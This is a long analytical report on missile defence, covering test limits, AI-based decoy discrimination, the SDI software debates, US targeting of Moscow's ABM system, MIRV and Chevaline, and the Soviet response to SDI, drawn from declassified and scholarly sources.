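The gaps in the tests matter even more than their small number. The agency first tested the system against a target of intercontinental range in 2017, and by the end of 2023 it had not run a test with several such targets at once. Nobody can rehearse a battle in which high-altitude nuclear explosions blind the radars and infrared sensors. Above all, the agency supplies its own targets, so it has never tried the system against the decoys an enemy would use. A confidence interval accounts only for chance variation among similar tests. If there is a one-in-three chance that unfamiliar decoys would defeat the system altogether, a thousand consecutive hits in tests without those decoys would not reduce that chance.

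Independent reviewers have made this complaint for decades. A panel under General Larry Welch warned in 1998 of a "rush to failure", and the National Academies found in 2012 that the government had fielded the system before fully testing it, because it valued speed. The American Physical Society considered attacks by one and by ten North Korean missiles. It concluded that no missile defence yet developed had been shown to work against realistic ICBM threats, and it expected American capabilities to remain low for 15 years.

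Recent wars have supplied some of the missing evidence, but for a different task from stopping ICBMs. When Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles at Israel in April 2024, about half failed on their own, and the defenders stopped an estimated 60% to 80% of the rest. Collins told Congress that American systems performed exactly as intended in the larger campaign of March 2026. However, ICBM warheads travel more than twice as fast as the missiles Iran used, and many of the interceptors in these battles work inside the atmosphere, where light decoys are useless. Letting through 20% of warheads, which is tolerable when they carry conventional explosives, would be catastrophic if they were nuclear.

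Even after using a missile defence in combat, its owner may not know how well it works. The Patriot seemed very successful during the 1991 Gulf War, but a congressional committee later found little evidence that it had hit more than a few Iraqi Scuds.

### Why AI makes test results harder to trust

These problems would exist without AI, but machine learning makes them worse because its performance depends on examples, and nobody has examples of a nuclear missile attack. The American Physical Society cites US intelligence assessments that North Korea has probably developed countermeasures, but North Korea has not yet demonstrated them on a long-range missile. An AI system trained to recognise these countermeasures would have to learn from guesses about what they look like.

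A rival can also tamper with the examples. Winter-Levy pointed out that America's adversaries have every reason to hide data about their decoys, and could manipulate their own missile tests to mislead an AI trained on observations of those tests. A rival might, for instance, fly decoys that always tumble slightly faster than its warheads. American sensors would record the difference, and a classifier trained on the recordings would rely on it. In wartime the rival would use decoys that tumble at the same rate as its warheads. A partial precedent is an American plan to deceive Soviet observers of interceptor tests that ended in 1984.

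This trick would be hard to catch, because engineers usually check a classifier on examples they held back from its training. If those examples came from the same staged flights, the classifier would score very well on them, and the owner would trust its defence more even though it had become easier to fool. A rival that had planted the false clue would know this and might feel less need for more warheads, unless it worried that the owner had noticed.

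Simulation can only partly make up for the lack of data. Engineers can run millions of simulated attacks, vary the number and behaviour of decoys, and find failures that no affordable series of flights would reveal. But they have to check the simulator against real tests, and for complete intercepts of long-range missiles they have about twenty flights. If the simulator and the classifier rest on the same assumptions about enemy decoys, testing one with the other will not show whether those assumptions are wrong.

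Each software update also makes earlier test results a less reliable guide. In the year before April 2026, the Missile Defense Agency sent warships 15 rapid updates to missile defence software it had already certified, to apply lessons from the Red Sea and Israel. It also delivered new software for its main discrimination radar in Alaska a year early. This speed helps in a long conventional war, where crews can see the next day whether a change worked. But retraining a machine learning model can change its behaviour on objects that have nothing to do with the reason for the update.

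A software update can improve a missile defence without changing the ships, radars and silos that a rival sees in satellite photographs. If an update raised the intercept probability from 40% to 70%, the rival would need 167 warheads instead of 84 to expect 50 to get through, and building the extra missiles would take years. A prudent rival would therefore build enough missiles in advance to overcome the best software that the existing hardware could run. The defence's owner could not easily reassure the rival, because any software it showed could be out of date the following week.

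### The software argument over SDI

Computer scientists argued about much of this in the 1980s. The replies to Parnas's criticism of the SDI software included more than McCarthy's point that programs can in principle be verified.

The most substantial response came from the Eastport Study Group, a panel that advised the SDI organisation and reported in December 1985. It agreed that a single, tightly centralised program would be a mistake, and recommended many battle stations that could each fight with little help from the others, so that engineers could test a few and infer how the whole would perform. Parnas answered that this inference holds only if the stations are truly independent. He argued that they would need one another's data to track missiles and decoys, and that a group of communicating programs is still one large program. Even if the stations exchanged no messages, he added,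 they would interact through the battle itself.

Other supporters compared the system to the American telephone network, which was vast, reliable and full of software. But the network had grown gradually, while millions of people used it and reported faults every day. Frederick Brooks, one of the most respected software engineers of the time, told Congress that the SDI software could be built with existing methods. Parnas had raised a somewhat different problem, that nobody could know beforehand whether the finished software would work.

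The Office of Technology Assessment came close to Parnas's view in its 1988 study of SDI. It judged that the defence would have a significant probability of catastrophic software failure the first time it was used in a real war, and it found no existing system similar enough to give reassurance. It did not say that failure was certain, so Soviet planners could not have counted on the defence failing.

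On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an incoming Scud, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's software had a small timing error that grew the longer it ran, and it had been running continuously for more than 100 hours, longer than its designers had expected. Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day.

### The case for expecting better

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation argues most directly that AI could make missile defence work. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, predicts that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold by doing most of the design, integration and paperwork. A country well ahead in AI could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit to stop any enemy missiles that survived its first strike. In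 Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million today. Defence would become cheaper than attack if the interceptor's price fell to $100,000.

But that example needs a hundredfold fall, and a tenfold one would only bring the two prices level. Pimpale's figures for two rocket companies also make the tenfold cut look optimistic. Research and administration account for between about half and 70% of their spending, so if AI did all of it for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. To go further, AI would have to cut manufacturing costs as well. Pimpale gives some reason to expect this, because design and testing make up most of the price of many components. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000 although its parts cost a few thousand.

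Most orbiting interceptors are on the wrong side of the Earth at any given moment, so on the CBO's assumptions, engaging one more missile in the same salvo takes about 780 more interceptors. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost $78 million to counter a $1 million missile. A better design might need fewer, but the defence would break even only at about ten interceptors per additional missile. Michael Griffin, a senior Pentagon official in the first Trump administration, has put the chance that such interceptors are physically or technically possible at under 1%, according to Defense Daily.

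Still, Pimpale's argument has an implication for testing that the article does not discuss. If interceptors cost $100,000 each, the agency could fire 400 in tests for $40 million, plus the cost of targets. If 240 of them hit, the confidence interval for the hit rate would run only from about 55% to 65%. Interceptors that strike during the boost phase would also avoid much of the decoy problem, because they would hit the missile before it released its decoys. The attacker could respond by launching many missiles at once or making them swerve, but both are much easier to imitate in a test than an unknown decoy.

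Layered defences could raise confidence too, as long as the layers fail for different reasons. A space-based interceptor that homes on a rocket's exhaust is unlikely to share a weakness with a ground-based one that picks out a warhead by radar. Two layers that relied on the same classifier would probably share its weaknesses, so putting AI "across the kill web" might reduce the benefit of having layers.

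Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification, can eliminate some doubts. Engineers could prove that the battle manager always responds in time, or never assigns more interceptors than it has. This kind of proof could have ruled out faults like the Dhahran clock error. But a proof about a classifier needs a definition of what a warhead looks like to a sensor, and the enemy can influence how its warheads look.

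### What would satisfy each side

To find out how well a missile defence works, its owner would need people to try to beat it. In 2010 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, recommended giving outside laboratories full inside knowledge of the missile defence programme so that they could run simulations and act as an opposing team. In the strongest version of such a test, the opposing team would build decoys that the defence's designers had never seen, choose the timing, launch several targets at once, and repeat the exercise after every major software update. An independent office would set the criteria for success beforehand and report the failures. Golden Dome's current arrangement has moved away from this, with more frequent tests but fewer people to check them.

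How much evidence a government needs depends on what it wants to do with the defence. If it wants insurance against one or two North Korean missiles, it can accept considerable doubt, because a poor defence is still better than none. If it planned to give up some of its own nuclear weapons or take greater risks in a crisis, it would need confidence that the defence could stop a large attack, which no proposed test programme could provide.

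A rival needs to know the most that the defence could do. Successful tests would not reassure it, and neither would failed ones if the owner might fix the fault with an update. Limits set by physics or by the number of interceptors would be more convincing. The CBO's imagined system could engage ten missiles at once in the boost phase. A rival that launched 60 together would get 50 past that layer even if the layer worked perfectly, and no software update could put more interceptors within reach. The CBO said the strategic effects of its system were unclear because they depended on "an adversary's perception of the defense's capability", as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

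The most informative test of a defence that depends on telling warheads from decoys would use the rival's real decoys. Neither side is likely to agree to this, because the rival would have to reveal its decoys and the owner would have to reveal which ones fooled its sensors. Without such a test, candid public test reports are one of the few ways a rival can learn about a defence's weaknesses from a source with no interest in misleading it. Withholding these reports may deny the rival useful information, but it also removes evidence that might have persuaded the rival's planners to build less.

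## How did American planners respond to Moscow's missile defence in the 1960s?

In the 1960s the Soviet Union had a missile defence around Moscow that might not have worked, and the United States had to plan how to get past it. American officials set aside a large force to destroy it, even though they had photographs of it and far more warheads than it could stop, and most agencies had a low opinion of it.

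### What the Soviet Union built

The Soviet Union began building an ABM system around Moscow in 1962 and put the first few interceptors into service in November 1967. The system eventually had 64 interceptors, which NATO called Galosh, at eight launch sites in a half-circle facing north-west. Each interceptor had a range of about 300 kilometres and carried a nuclear warhead of two to three megatons. The system was originally meant to stop eight incoming warheads at once. *The Protection Paradox* (Kristensen, McKinzie and Norris, 2004), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, says that by 1968 the requirement had shrunk to a single warhead or strike.

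The radars were the system's weakest part. Two large early-warning radars called Hen House, at Skrunda in Latvia and Olenegorsk in the far north, watched the route American ICBMs would take. Dog House, near Moscow, tracked incoming warheads, and smaller radars at the launch sites guided the interceptors. The American national intelligence estimate of November 1967, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses*, reported that an attacker could saturate the system or exhaust its interceptors, that American submarines could fire from directions the radars did not cover, and that no component could withstand a nearby nuclear explosion.

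The Tallinn system, named after the place where American intelligence first detected it, was much larger. By 1968 it had nearly 30 working complexes, mostly across the north-western approaches to the Soviet Union, and about as many under construction. A complex usually had three launch sites with six launchers each. Its missile, the SA-5, was clearly useful against high-flying aircraft, but American agencies disagreed about whether it could also stop ballistic missiles.

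### What American intelligence believed

The CIA's director, Richard Helms, explained the disagreement to the president in late 1966, in a *Memorandum From Director of Central Intelligence Helms to President Johnson*. Helms thought Tallinn was an air defence but could not rule out the other possibility. The agencies' views changed over the next two years, as the 1967 estimate and its successor, *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968), show:

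| Agency | November 1966 | November 1967 | October 1968 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Probably air defence only | Could defend only itself against missiles | Missile defence unlikely but possible |
| Defense Intelligence Agency | More likely missile defence | Missile defence unlikely but possible | Agreed with the CIA |
| Air Force | More likely missile defence | Significant missile defence | Dissented from the CIA's view |
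| Army | More likely missile defence | Missile defence over much of its area | Dissented from the CIA's view |
| Navy | Probably air defence only | Negligible missile defence | No recorded dissent |

Kristensen and colleagues group the Defense Intelligence Agency with the Air Force in late 1967, but by then its director had largely adopted the CIA's position. He reasoned that with nuclear warheads and suitable computers, each Tallinn site could protect itself and its surroundings. With data from the large radars as well, about 30 complexes could defend whole regions. The question was hard to settle because nobody could prove that these additions were absent, even though there was no sign of them.

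Helms was confident of detecting another Moscow-type system two or three years before it became operational, because the launchers and radars were so easy to see. But the changes needed to turn the Tallinn system into a missile defence would mostly have been hidden in its warheads, computers and data links, as a software upgrade would be today.

The agencies' interests explain some of the disagreement. The Army was developing America's own ABM system, and the Air Force owned the ICBMs that Tallinn might stop, so both had reasons to take it seriously. But the Navy was the most dismissive, even though a strong Soviet defence would have helped to justify its forthcoming Poseidon missile. Kristensen noted in a later article that the SA-5 turned out to have little capability against missiles, so the Navy had been closer to the truth.

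### The plan to destroy the defences

On 1 January 1968 a plan to attack both systems became part of the Single Integrated Operational Plan, the American plan for nuclear war. This comes from a partly declassified official history of Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command that operated the ICBMs. According to the passage Kristensen quotes, Minuteman ICBMs and Polaris submarine missiles would first hit the Hen House radars and the Tallinn sites defending them, and then Dog House and the Moscow system. The attack would involve "more than 100 Minuteman", about a tenth of the American ICBM force at the time.

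The other figures often cited for this plan come from a reconstruction by Kristensen and colleagues. They assumed 112 Minutemen and six Polaris missiles, carrying 130 warheads with a combined yield of about 115 megatons. They assigned eight Minutemen to each of the eight Moscow launch sites and to each of the six Tallinn complexes close enough to the early-warning radars to use their data. They calculated that two warheads could destroy a launch site if neither was intercepted, and concluded that the planners had added the other six because they feared the interceptors. In the terms of the 50-warhead example, sending eight warheads so that two arrive means planning against an intercept probability of 75%.

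That conclusion is less certain than the total number of missiles. The figure of eight per target comes from dividing 112 missiles among 14 targets. If the planners aimed separately at all three launch sites in each Tallinn complex, there were 26 targets with about four missiles each, and the implied intercept probability falls to just over half. The reconstruction also includes all eight Moscow sites, although only a few interceptors were in service when the plan took effect. Kristensen and colleagues worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council and were arguing against the Bush administration's missile defence, but the figure of more than 100 Minutemen comes from the Air Force's historian.

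This is strong evidence that a defence widely thought to be weak can draw a large response. The two governments largely agreed about its quality. American analysts generally agreed that neither system could cope with a large attack, and the Soviet Union had itself reduced its requirements for the Moscow system. American planners still prepared for a more capable defence than American analysts expected.

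The targeting plan is much weaker evidence of an arms buildup. Assigning existing missiles to new targets costs far less than building more, and the United States kept to its ceiling of 1,000 Minutemen. However, a missile aimed at a radar could not be used against anything else.

The planners worried that interceptors near Moscow would destroy some of the ICBMs flying over the city towards Soviet missile silos. The plan was not mainly about preserving the ability to retaliate. McNamara had judged in 1966 that the programmed missile force would be adequate for retaliation against Soviet society even if the Tallinn system worked or the Soviet Union extended the Moscow defence to other cities.

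The defence made Moscow's surroundings a more important target. In the reconstruction, 70 warheads fall on the Moscow system alone, and Soviet planners in the early 1970s expected at least 60 one-megaton warheads to be aimed at the city. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that by 1989, when an upgraded system had 100 interceptors, suppressing it would have taken more than 200 warheads. They had no declassified total on which to base the 1989 estimate.

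### Preparing for more than the expected threat

While the Air Force planned with the missiles it had, McNamara's office had to decide what to buy. In December 1962 McNamara advised President Kennedy to take the number of strategic weapons the country required "and double it and buy it", according to a transcript quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Action, Reaction* (2014). He later made this caution more systematic in his annual memoranda to the president, which tested American forces against both the Soviet threat that intelligence expected and a "higher-than-expected" one, also known as the greater-than-expected threat. The memorandum for the 1967 budget, *Recommended FY67 71 SRF* (1966), already had a separate section on this higher threat.

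In the following year's memorandum, McNamara analysed a hypothetical Soviet defence that would have 2,475 reliable long-range interceptors and 1,800 short-range ones by fiscal year 1972, at a cost of about $25 billion. The Moscow system ended up with 64 interceptors. McNamara found that the United States would still keep its second-strike capability against the hypothetical defence if Poseidon missiles replaced Polaris on 31 submarines and Minuteman missiles carried decoys and other penetration aids to help warheads get through. He recommended both, at a five-year cost of about $3.2 billion for Poseidon and a little over $200 million for the penetration aids. He also judged Poseidon much more effective per dollar than Polaris.

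In the December 1966 memorandum on Nike-X, the American missile defence system then in development, McNamara wrote that the United States had to plan on the Soviet Union having missile defences for its major cities by the early 1970s. Some of the memorandum's calculations assumed that the Soviet defence would be as good as Nike-X, although McNamara believed that the systems the Soviets were building were "far inferior".

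Yet McNamara had serious doubts about Nike-X. He warned that even about 100 test launches would not show that it could handle a large, sophisticated attack, reliably recognise decoys or see through the effects of nuclear explosions. Its programmers would also have to foresee every eventuality. He insisted that no defence of this kind could replace the ability to retaliate. He therefore gave the defence that American missiles might have to penetrate more credit than the one Americans might have to rely on, but his casualty calculations assumed that both countries' systems would work well.

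This caution had limits. McNamara turned down the Joint Chiefs' $333 million request to buy penetration aids for Polaris, and saw no need yet to commit to extra Poseidon submarines or a new ICBM. He dismissed even more extreme Soviet threats as too unlikely to justify spending on them.

Planners acted so far ahead of the evidence partly because of long lead times. McNamara allowed for this in his 1967 speech on the action-reaction phenomenon, where he said that states respond to "realistically potential actions" as well as to actual ones. He also assured Americans that all their strategic forces carried devices to ensure that they would penetrate Soviet defences. A year earlier, a panel of the Defense Science Board (1966), which advises the Pentagon, had been less confident. It said that the Soviet deployment was making the United States speed up its penetration aids, but called these aids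 "relatively primitive" and warned that Soviet defences might cope with them. Planners therefore had to allow for uncertainty about how good both the Soviet defence and their own countermeasures were.

The strategist Albert Wohlstetter called McNamara's theory a "portentous tautology", and Harold Brown, a later defense secretary, observed that the Soviet Union built up whether the United States did or not. Some of the evidence supports these critics. The Soviet Union cut the Moscow system back from a planned 96 launchers while American warhead programmes were growing, and the American estimates do not link the rapid Soviet ICBM buildup to doubts about that system. McNamara suggested instead that the Soviet Union might be trying to match the size of the American force.

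The 1967 estimate describes Soviet air defences as reactions to American bombers. When the bombers began to practise flying low, the Soviet Union deployed interceptors and missiles suited to lower altitudes. When the bombers acquired missiles they could launch from a distance, it deployed longer-range aircraft and the Tallinn system. If that is right, Tallinn was a response to bombers, and American planners then targeted it with ICBMs partly because they could not rule out that it was a missile defence.

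### Was MIRV built to beat missile defences?

The largest buildup that might be traced to Moscow's defence came from multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to different targets. In his Nike-X memorandum, McNamara projected that the United States would have 6,931 warheads on fewer than 1,700 long-range missiles by mid-1976.

MIRVs are well suited to getting past a defence because they carry real warheads, which a defence cannot safely ignore, whereas a good radar might screen out decoys. The physicist Richard Garwin later recalled that McNamara wanted MIRVs as insurance against a defence the Soviet Union might one day build, while the armed services simply wanted to hit more targets. *MIRV* (Ruchonnet, 1976), a formerly secret history written at the Livermore weapons laboratory, likewise gives two "entirely independent reasons" for the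 programme: penetrating defences and covering a growing list of targets.

The case study *The Origin of MIRV* argues that the United States put several separately aimed warheads on each missile, a system known as MIRV, mainly to hit more targets. It quotes John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, who told the Senate that planners in 1961 and 1962 had found more targets than they had Minuteman missiles. Splitting each missile's payload solved the problem, and they found only later that it could be equally useful against defences. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird also denied that MIRV was a response to Galosh, Moscow's missile defence, saying that Congress had begun paying for MIRV before the United States knew that Galosh existed.

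Planners can respond to a defence they only expect, so Laird's timing does not settle the matter. Ruchonnet writes that Soviet development of missile defences was confirmed in 1960. According to CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, the Air Force's work on penetration aids accelerated in 1961 alongside new intelligence on Soviet defences. The Navy's programme also began with defences in mind. In November 1963 the Navy received permission to design a successor to Polaris that would be better at reaching defended cities, and the Pentagon did not tell it to add MIRVs and greater accuracy until a year later.

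McNamara also had a bureaucratic reason to like MIRVs. The Joint Chiefs wanted more ICBMs and an American ABM system. MIRVs let him cover more targets without buying more ICBMs, and they supported his argument that an attacker could overwhelm any defence.

Later events are the best test of these explanations. According to Krepon's *Why MIRV?*, Foster called MIRV "our hedge" in 1969 and said that it could become negotiable if the Soviet Union proved not to be defending its cities. The United States kept its MIRVs even after the ABM Treaty of 1972, and Garwin recalled that it never really considered giving them up. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, now justified MIRVs as "our counterweight to the growing Soviet numbers" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2016), when the Soviet Union was producing 200 to 300 new missiles a year.

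The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1975, although there was no extensive American defence to penetrate. Ruchonnet wrote the Livermore history partly to explain why. The most likely answer is that having more warheads was reason enough. Fear of Soviet defences probably sped up the American programme and made it easier to justify, but the United States would probably have built MIRVs without it. The desire for more warheads and the fear of defences also overlapped, because each radar and launch site in a plan to suppress defences was one more target to cover.

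### Britain and Chevaline

Britain had far fewer warheads to spare. Its first Polaris submarine, which went on patrol in June 1968, carried 48 warheads on 16 missiles, and Moscow's system would soon have 64 interceptors. Galosh was meant to destroy warheads by setting off nuclear explosions near them in space, and Britain's warheads were vulnerable to this. British ministers had worried about being left behind even before the submarines sailed. In January 1965, after the Americans announced Poseidon, the foreign secretary, Patrick Gordon Walker, complained to the prime minister that Britain's brand-new weapon was already becoming obsolete, according to an account published by the British Academy.

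Moscow's defences were a problem for Britain partly because it had chosen the city as a target. In 1962 Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee had set two standards for unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union, the destruction of five cities or of twenty, and both lists included Moscow. *Unacceptable Damage* (2012), a campaign group's history of British targeting, describes a study that the Ministry of Defence began in 1972 because it feared that Polaris would become ineffective against Moscow's defences. One argument for continuing to threaten defended places was that the Soviet Union had shown which areas it valued most by defending them. The British were not greatly worried by the Tallinn system, because a 1970 study had concluded that its interceptors were no threat to Polaris.

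Ministers settled on a remedy in 1972: a redesigned upper section for Britain's Polaris missiles, later called Chevaline, whose specific purpose was to get past the Moscow system. It combined decoys with warheads hardened against radiation from nuclear interceptors, and it could manoeuvre its payload in space. Unlike a MIRV system, it could not aim its warheads at separate targets, so the desire to cover more targets cannot explain why Britain built it. Chevaline is therefore better evidence than MIRV that a missile defence can cause a rival to build new weapons, although Britain improved its existing missiles rather than enlarging its fleet.

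Defence Secretary Francis Pym told Parliament in January 1980 that the work would cost about £1,000 million, according to Hansard (1980), the official record of debates. The original Polaris force had cost some £330 million between 1963 and 1972, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard (1985). British prices roughly quadrupled between the mid-1960s and 1980, so the upgrade probably cost somewhat less than the original force in real terms.

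Pym justified the expense by pointing out that the Soviet Union was still improving its defences within the limits of the ABM Treaty. Chevaline entered service in 1982, ten years after the decision to build it. By then the Soviet Union had cut the Moscow system from 64 interceptors to 32 while preparing to modernise it. The improved system, with 100 interceptors, was not formally complete until 1989 or fully working until 1995, a year before Chevaline's deployment ended.

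## How did the Soviet Union respond to the Strategic Defense Initiative?

Soviet planners in the 1980s had to respond to a defence that existed only as research and whose design kept changing, whereas American planners in the 1960s could photograph the defence they feared.

President Reagan announced the aim of SDI on 23 March 1983, calling for weapons that could destroy Soviet ballistic missiles before they reached the United States. He formally set up the programme the following January. It first concentrated on directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and particle beams, which would fire at missiles from orbit. By the end of the decade the emphasis had moved to Brilliant Pebbles, small orbiting interceptors that would ram missiles during the boost phase. Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, consider this more or less the same idea as Golden Dome's orbiting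 interceptors. SDI had cost more than $30 billion and deployed no defence by the time Defense Secretary Les Aspin declared it over in May 1993.

For years, accounts of the Soviet response came mainly from memoirs, whose writers tended to claim both that they had seen SDI's limits early and that it had worried them greatly. Better evidence came from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defence industry from 1974 to 1990 and kept copies of official documents. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, used these papers to reconstruct the Soviet response in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017). The papers are one official's collection, but they include programme schedules and cost estimates that were not written for the public.

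### What Moscow feared

Soviet leaders immediately accused the United States of trying to blunt their ability to retaliate after an American first strike. American intelligence reasoned the same way about Soviet defences. In an estimate from the period, quoted by Podvig, it judged that Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their missile defences against a full American attack, but would value them against a retaliation already weakened by a Soviet first strike.

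The accusation rested on little analysis at first. The Military Industrial Commission, which oversaw Soviet weapons programmes, planned about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned SDI. But soon after Reagan's speech it asked a group of scientists, officers and industry officials, led by the physicist Evgeny Velikhov, to assess directed-energy weapons. The group concluded that even prototypes were unlikely before about 2000. Soviet engineers had reason to be sceptical, because their own missile defence laser programme, Terra-3, had ended in 1978 after failing to show that it could stop a warhead.

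Some Soviet officials also feared that SDI could be used to attack. Westwick (2008), in *The strategic offense initiative?*, argues that historians have neglected this fear of "space-strike weapons", orbiting lasers that could hit targets on the ground almost instantly. In June 1985 Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, wrote to Reagan that it made no difference whether missiles or lasers carried out a disarming first strike, except that lasers would be faster. A few weeks earlier, two American analysts had calculated that lasers powerful enough for missile defence could burn down a city in minutes.

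American officials did not take this fear very seriously. Physicists from the National Academy of Sciences told the State Department in 1986 that such weapons were feasible but much less effective than nuclear ones. Fred Ikle, a senior Pentagon official, argued in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger that Soviet experts knew it would be "foolishly expensive" to put such weapons in orbit. In the same letter to Reagan, Gorbachev answered that governments judge a weapon by its capabilities, not by what its owner says it is for. The fear was separate from doubts about whether the shield would work, and a missile that could get past the shield would not have removed it.

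### The programmes of July 1985

On 15 July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large research and development programmes, despite the Velikhov commission's finding. D-20 covered ground-based missile defence, including a new system for Moscow and short-range defences for missile silos. SK-1000 covered space-based missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and weapons for attacking the ground from orbit. The aim was to have the technology ready by 1995 in case the Soviet Union needed a multilayered defence of its own, but the decision did not commit it to deploying anything.

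The defence industry had promoted these programmes, and Podvig argues that it used SDI to get money for work it already wanted to do. Most of the projects were older than SDI. The ministry behind SK-1000 included the Mir space station and almost every Soviet satellite and launcher then in development in the programme, probably because this made their funding more secure. The sceptical technical studies did not block the programmes, since they too recommended further research on directed energy.

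Political and military leaders who worried that missile defences would be destabilising had no alternative to offer. They also thought that the arms control treaties were collapsing, because Washington was openly considering whether to abandon the limits of SALT II, an earlier agreement on offensive weapons. The July decision therefore owed at least as much to the industry's interests and the poor state of arms control as to any caution about the worst that SDI might achieve.

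### The flight of Skif-DM

Work on Skif, a space-based laser for attacking satellites, had begun in 1976. By 1984 its designers still lacked a suitable laser, so the ministry ordered a demonstration spacecraft that would carry a different laser and fly by the end of 1987. The decisions of July 1985 moved the flight to 1986, although a spacecraft built that quickly could be little more than a mock-up. The industry wanted to justify the rest of its programme by showing that it could build complex systems in space.

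The spacecraft, Skif-DM, was 37 metres long and weighed about 80 tonnes. By late 1986 its builders had added a radar and a low-power laser for tracking targets, a set of targets for it to release, and an exhaust system for a future laser weapon. But by then Gorbachev was trying to persuade the United States not to test weapons in space. In February 1987 officials cancelled the experiments that resembled weapon tests. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved the launch only at the last moment, in May.

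Skif-DM took off on 15 May 1987 but never reached orbit. The new Energiya rocket performed well, but the spacecraft was facing the wrong way when it fired its own engines, and it fell into the South Pacific. Podvig blames a software error in the spacecraft's guidance system, while Westwick blames a faulty sensor. By September all work on the next spacecraft had stopped. The Soviet leadership had approved the project in 1985 to preserve the strategic balance, but two years later saw it as an obstacle to an arms agreement.

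### Reykjavik

Gorbachev was trying to change course before Skif-DM flew. In March 1986 he asked his advisers whether they should be less afraid of SDI, and said they had to overcome an "obsession" with it. As he prepared to meet Reagan at Reykjavik that October, his aide Anatoly Chernyaev advised him not to tie missile defence to cuts in strategic weapons at the outset. According to a history published by Hoover Press, Chernyaev wanted to link it to a ban on nuclear tests instead, reasoning that without tests there would be no SDI. Gorbachev accepted most of this advice, but at the summit missile defence and the cuts became inseparable.

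*The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains both governments' records of the Reykjavik summit. Gorbachev offered to halve strategic weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe if both countries promised not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The American side proposed to eliminate all ballistic missiles within ten years while it continued testing SDI. The two leaders even discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. But Gorbachev insisted on keeping SDI research in the laboratory. Yonas (2016), SDI's first chief scientist, remembers his final position as "It's laboratory or goodbye." Reagan would not agree, so the talks failed.

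By then Gorbachev's scientists had told him that SDI probably would not work, and that the Soviet Union could counter it cheaply if it did. His refusal may still have been prudent. Under the American proposal, the Soviet Union would have given up its ballistic missiles just as the United States was finishing its tests, and a defence too weak to stop thousands of warheads might have stopped a few hidden ones. The Soviet adviser Georgy Arbatov told Paul Nitze that the proposal called for "an exceptional level of trust".

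Reagan, who thought of SDI as insurance against a madman with nuclear missiles, offered to share the technology. Gorbachev dismissed the offer, saying that the United States would not even share milking machines. If he had believed it, the offer would have solved the problem of secrecy, but he still could not have learned how well SDI would work, because the Americans did not know either.

On 14 October, two days after the summit, the Politburo asked the Ministry of Defence what forces the Soviet Union would need if the two countries agreed on reductions. It also asked the military and the defence industry to speed up work on ways to defeat an American defence, especially its space-based part. By the end of the month Gorbachev and his foreign minister were discussing a softer position on SDI that would allow tests in the air and at ground test sites but not in orbit.

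### Cheaper ways to defeat SDI

The Politburo's request led to two countermeasure programmes. They were submitted in July 1987 to the Defence Council, which was in charge of Soviet military policy, and were approved soon afterwards. One, Protivodeystviye ("counteraction"), was meant to help missiles survive an attack and get past a defence. Its designers studied faster-burning engines, coatings to absorb a laser's heat, rotating missiles to spread that heat, and warheads that could manoeuvre or glide. The other, Kontseptsiya-R, was for attacking SDI's satellites.

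Faster-burning engines would leave an orbiting interceptor less time to reach the missile. Richard Garwin pointed out in 1990 that the Soviet Union could build missiles that burned for only 100 seconds, compared with about 186 for its existing Topol, if it accepted a smaller payload. In a simple model used by Stein and colleagues, an interceptor's reach is its speed multiplied by the burn time left after the defence detects the launch and decides to fire. If detection and decision take 30 seconds and the interceptor flies at six kilometres a second, it can reach a Topol from 936 kilometres away but the faster-burning missile from only 420. The area it covers shrinks by a factor of about five, so the defence would need about five times as many interceptors in orbit to stop the same number of missiles launched from one small area.

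The most striking Soviet idea was the "modular missile", which would split into several separately powered second stages early in its flight. A defence that had been tracking one target would suddenly face as many as ten. The Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2025), which Podvig runs, published Soviet estimates from about 1987 of how many warheads would get past the space-based part of SDI. Applied to the example of a state that wants 50 warheads to arrive, they give the following numbers:

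| Missile | Warheads on each | Share getting past interceptors | Share getting past interceptors and lasers | Missiles needed for 50 warheads against both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-36M2 (improved) | 10 | 13–16% | 5–6% | 84–100 |
| R-36M3 (modular) | 8 | 70–75% | 65–70% | 9–10 |
| RT-23UTTH (improved) | 10 | 13–28% | 6–15% | 34–84 |
| RT-23M (modular) | 5–10 | 40–45% | 35–40% | 13–29 |

These estimates warrant some scepticism, because they came from the institutions that built the missiles and stood to gain from the work. The modular design would also have reduced the missiles' payload. Podvig considers the loss insignificant, but the larger missile's payload would have fallen by 27%, from 8,740 kilograms to 6,400. Still, the estimates from their own experts gave Soviet leaders a reason to think they could deal with SDI without matching it.

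Attacking the satellites also looked cheap. The Soviets estimated that Kontseptsiya-R would cost about 5% as much as D-20 and less than 1% as much as SK-1000. The second comparison is a little unfair, since SK-1000 included most of the Soviet space programme.

None of the Protivodeystviye countermeasures entered service. Officials had designed them as contingency plans in case the two countries failed to agree on reductions or the United States left the ABM Treaty. The Soviet Union was also halfway through replacing its missiles, and it could build any changes into the next generation, due in the mid-1990s.

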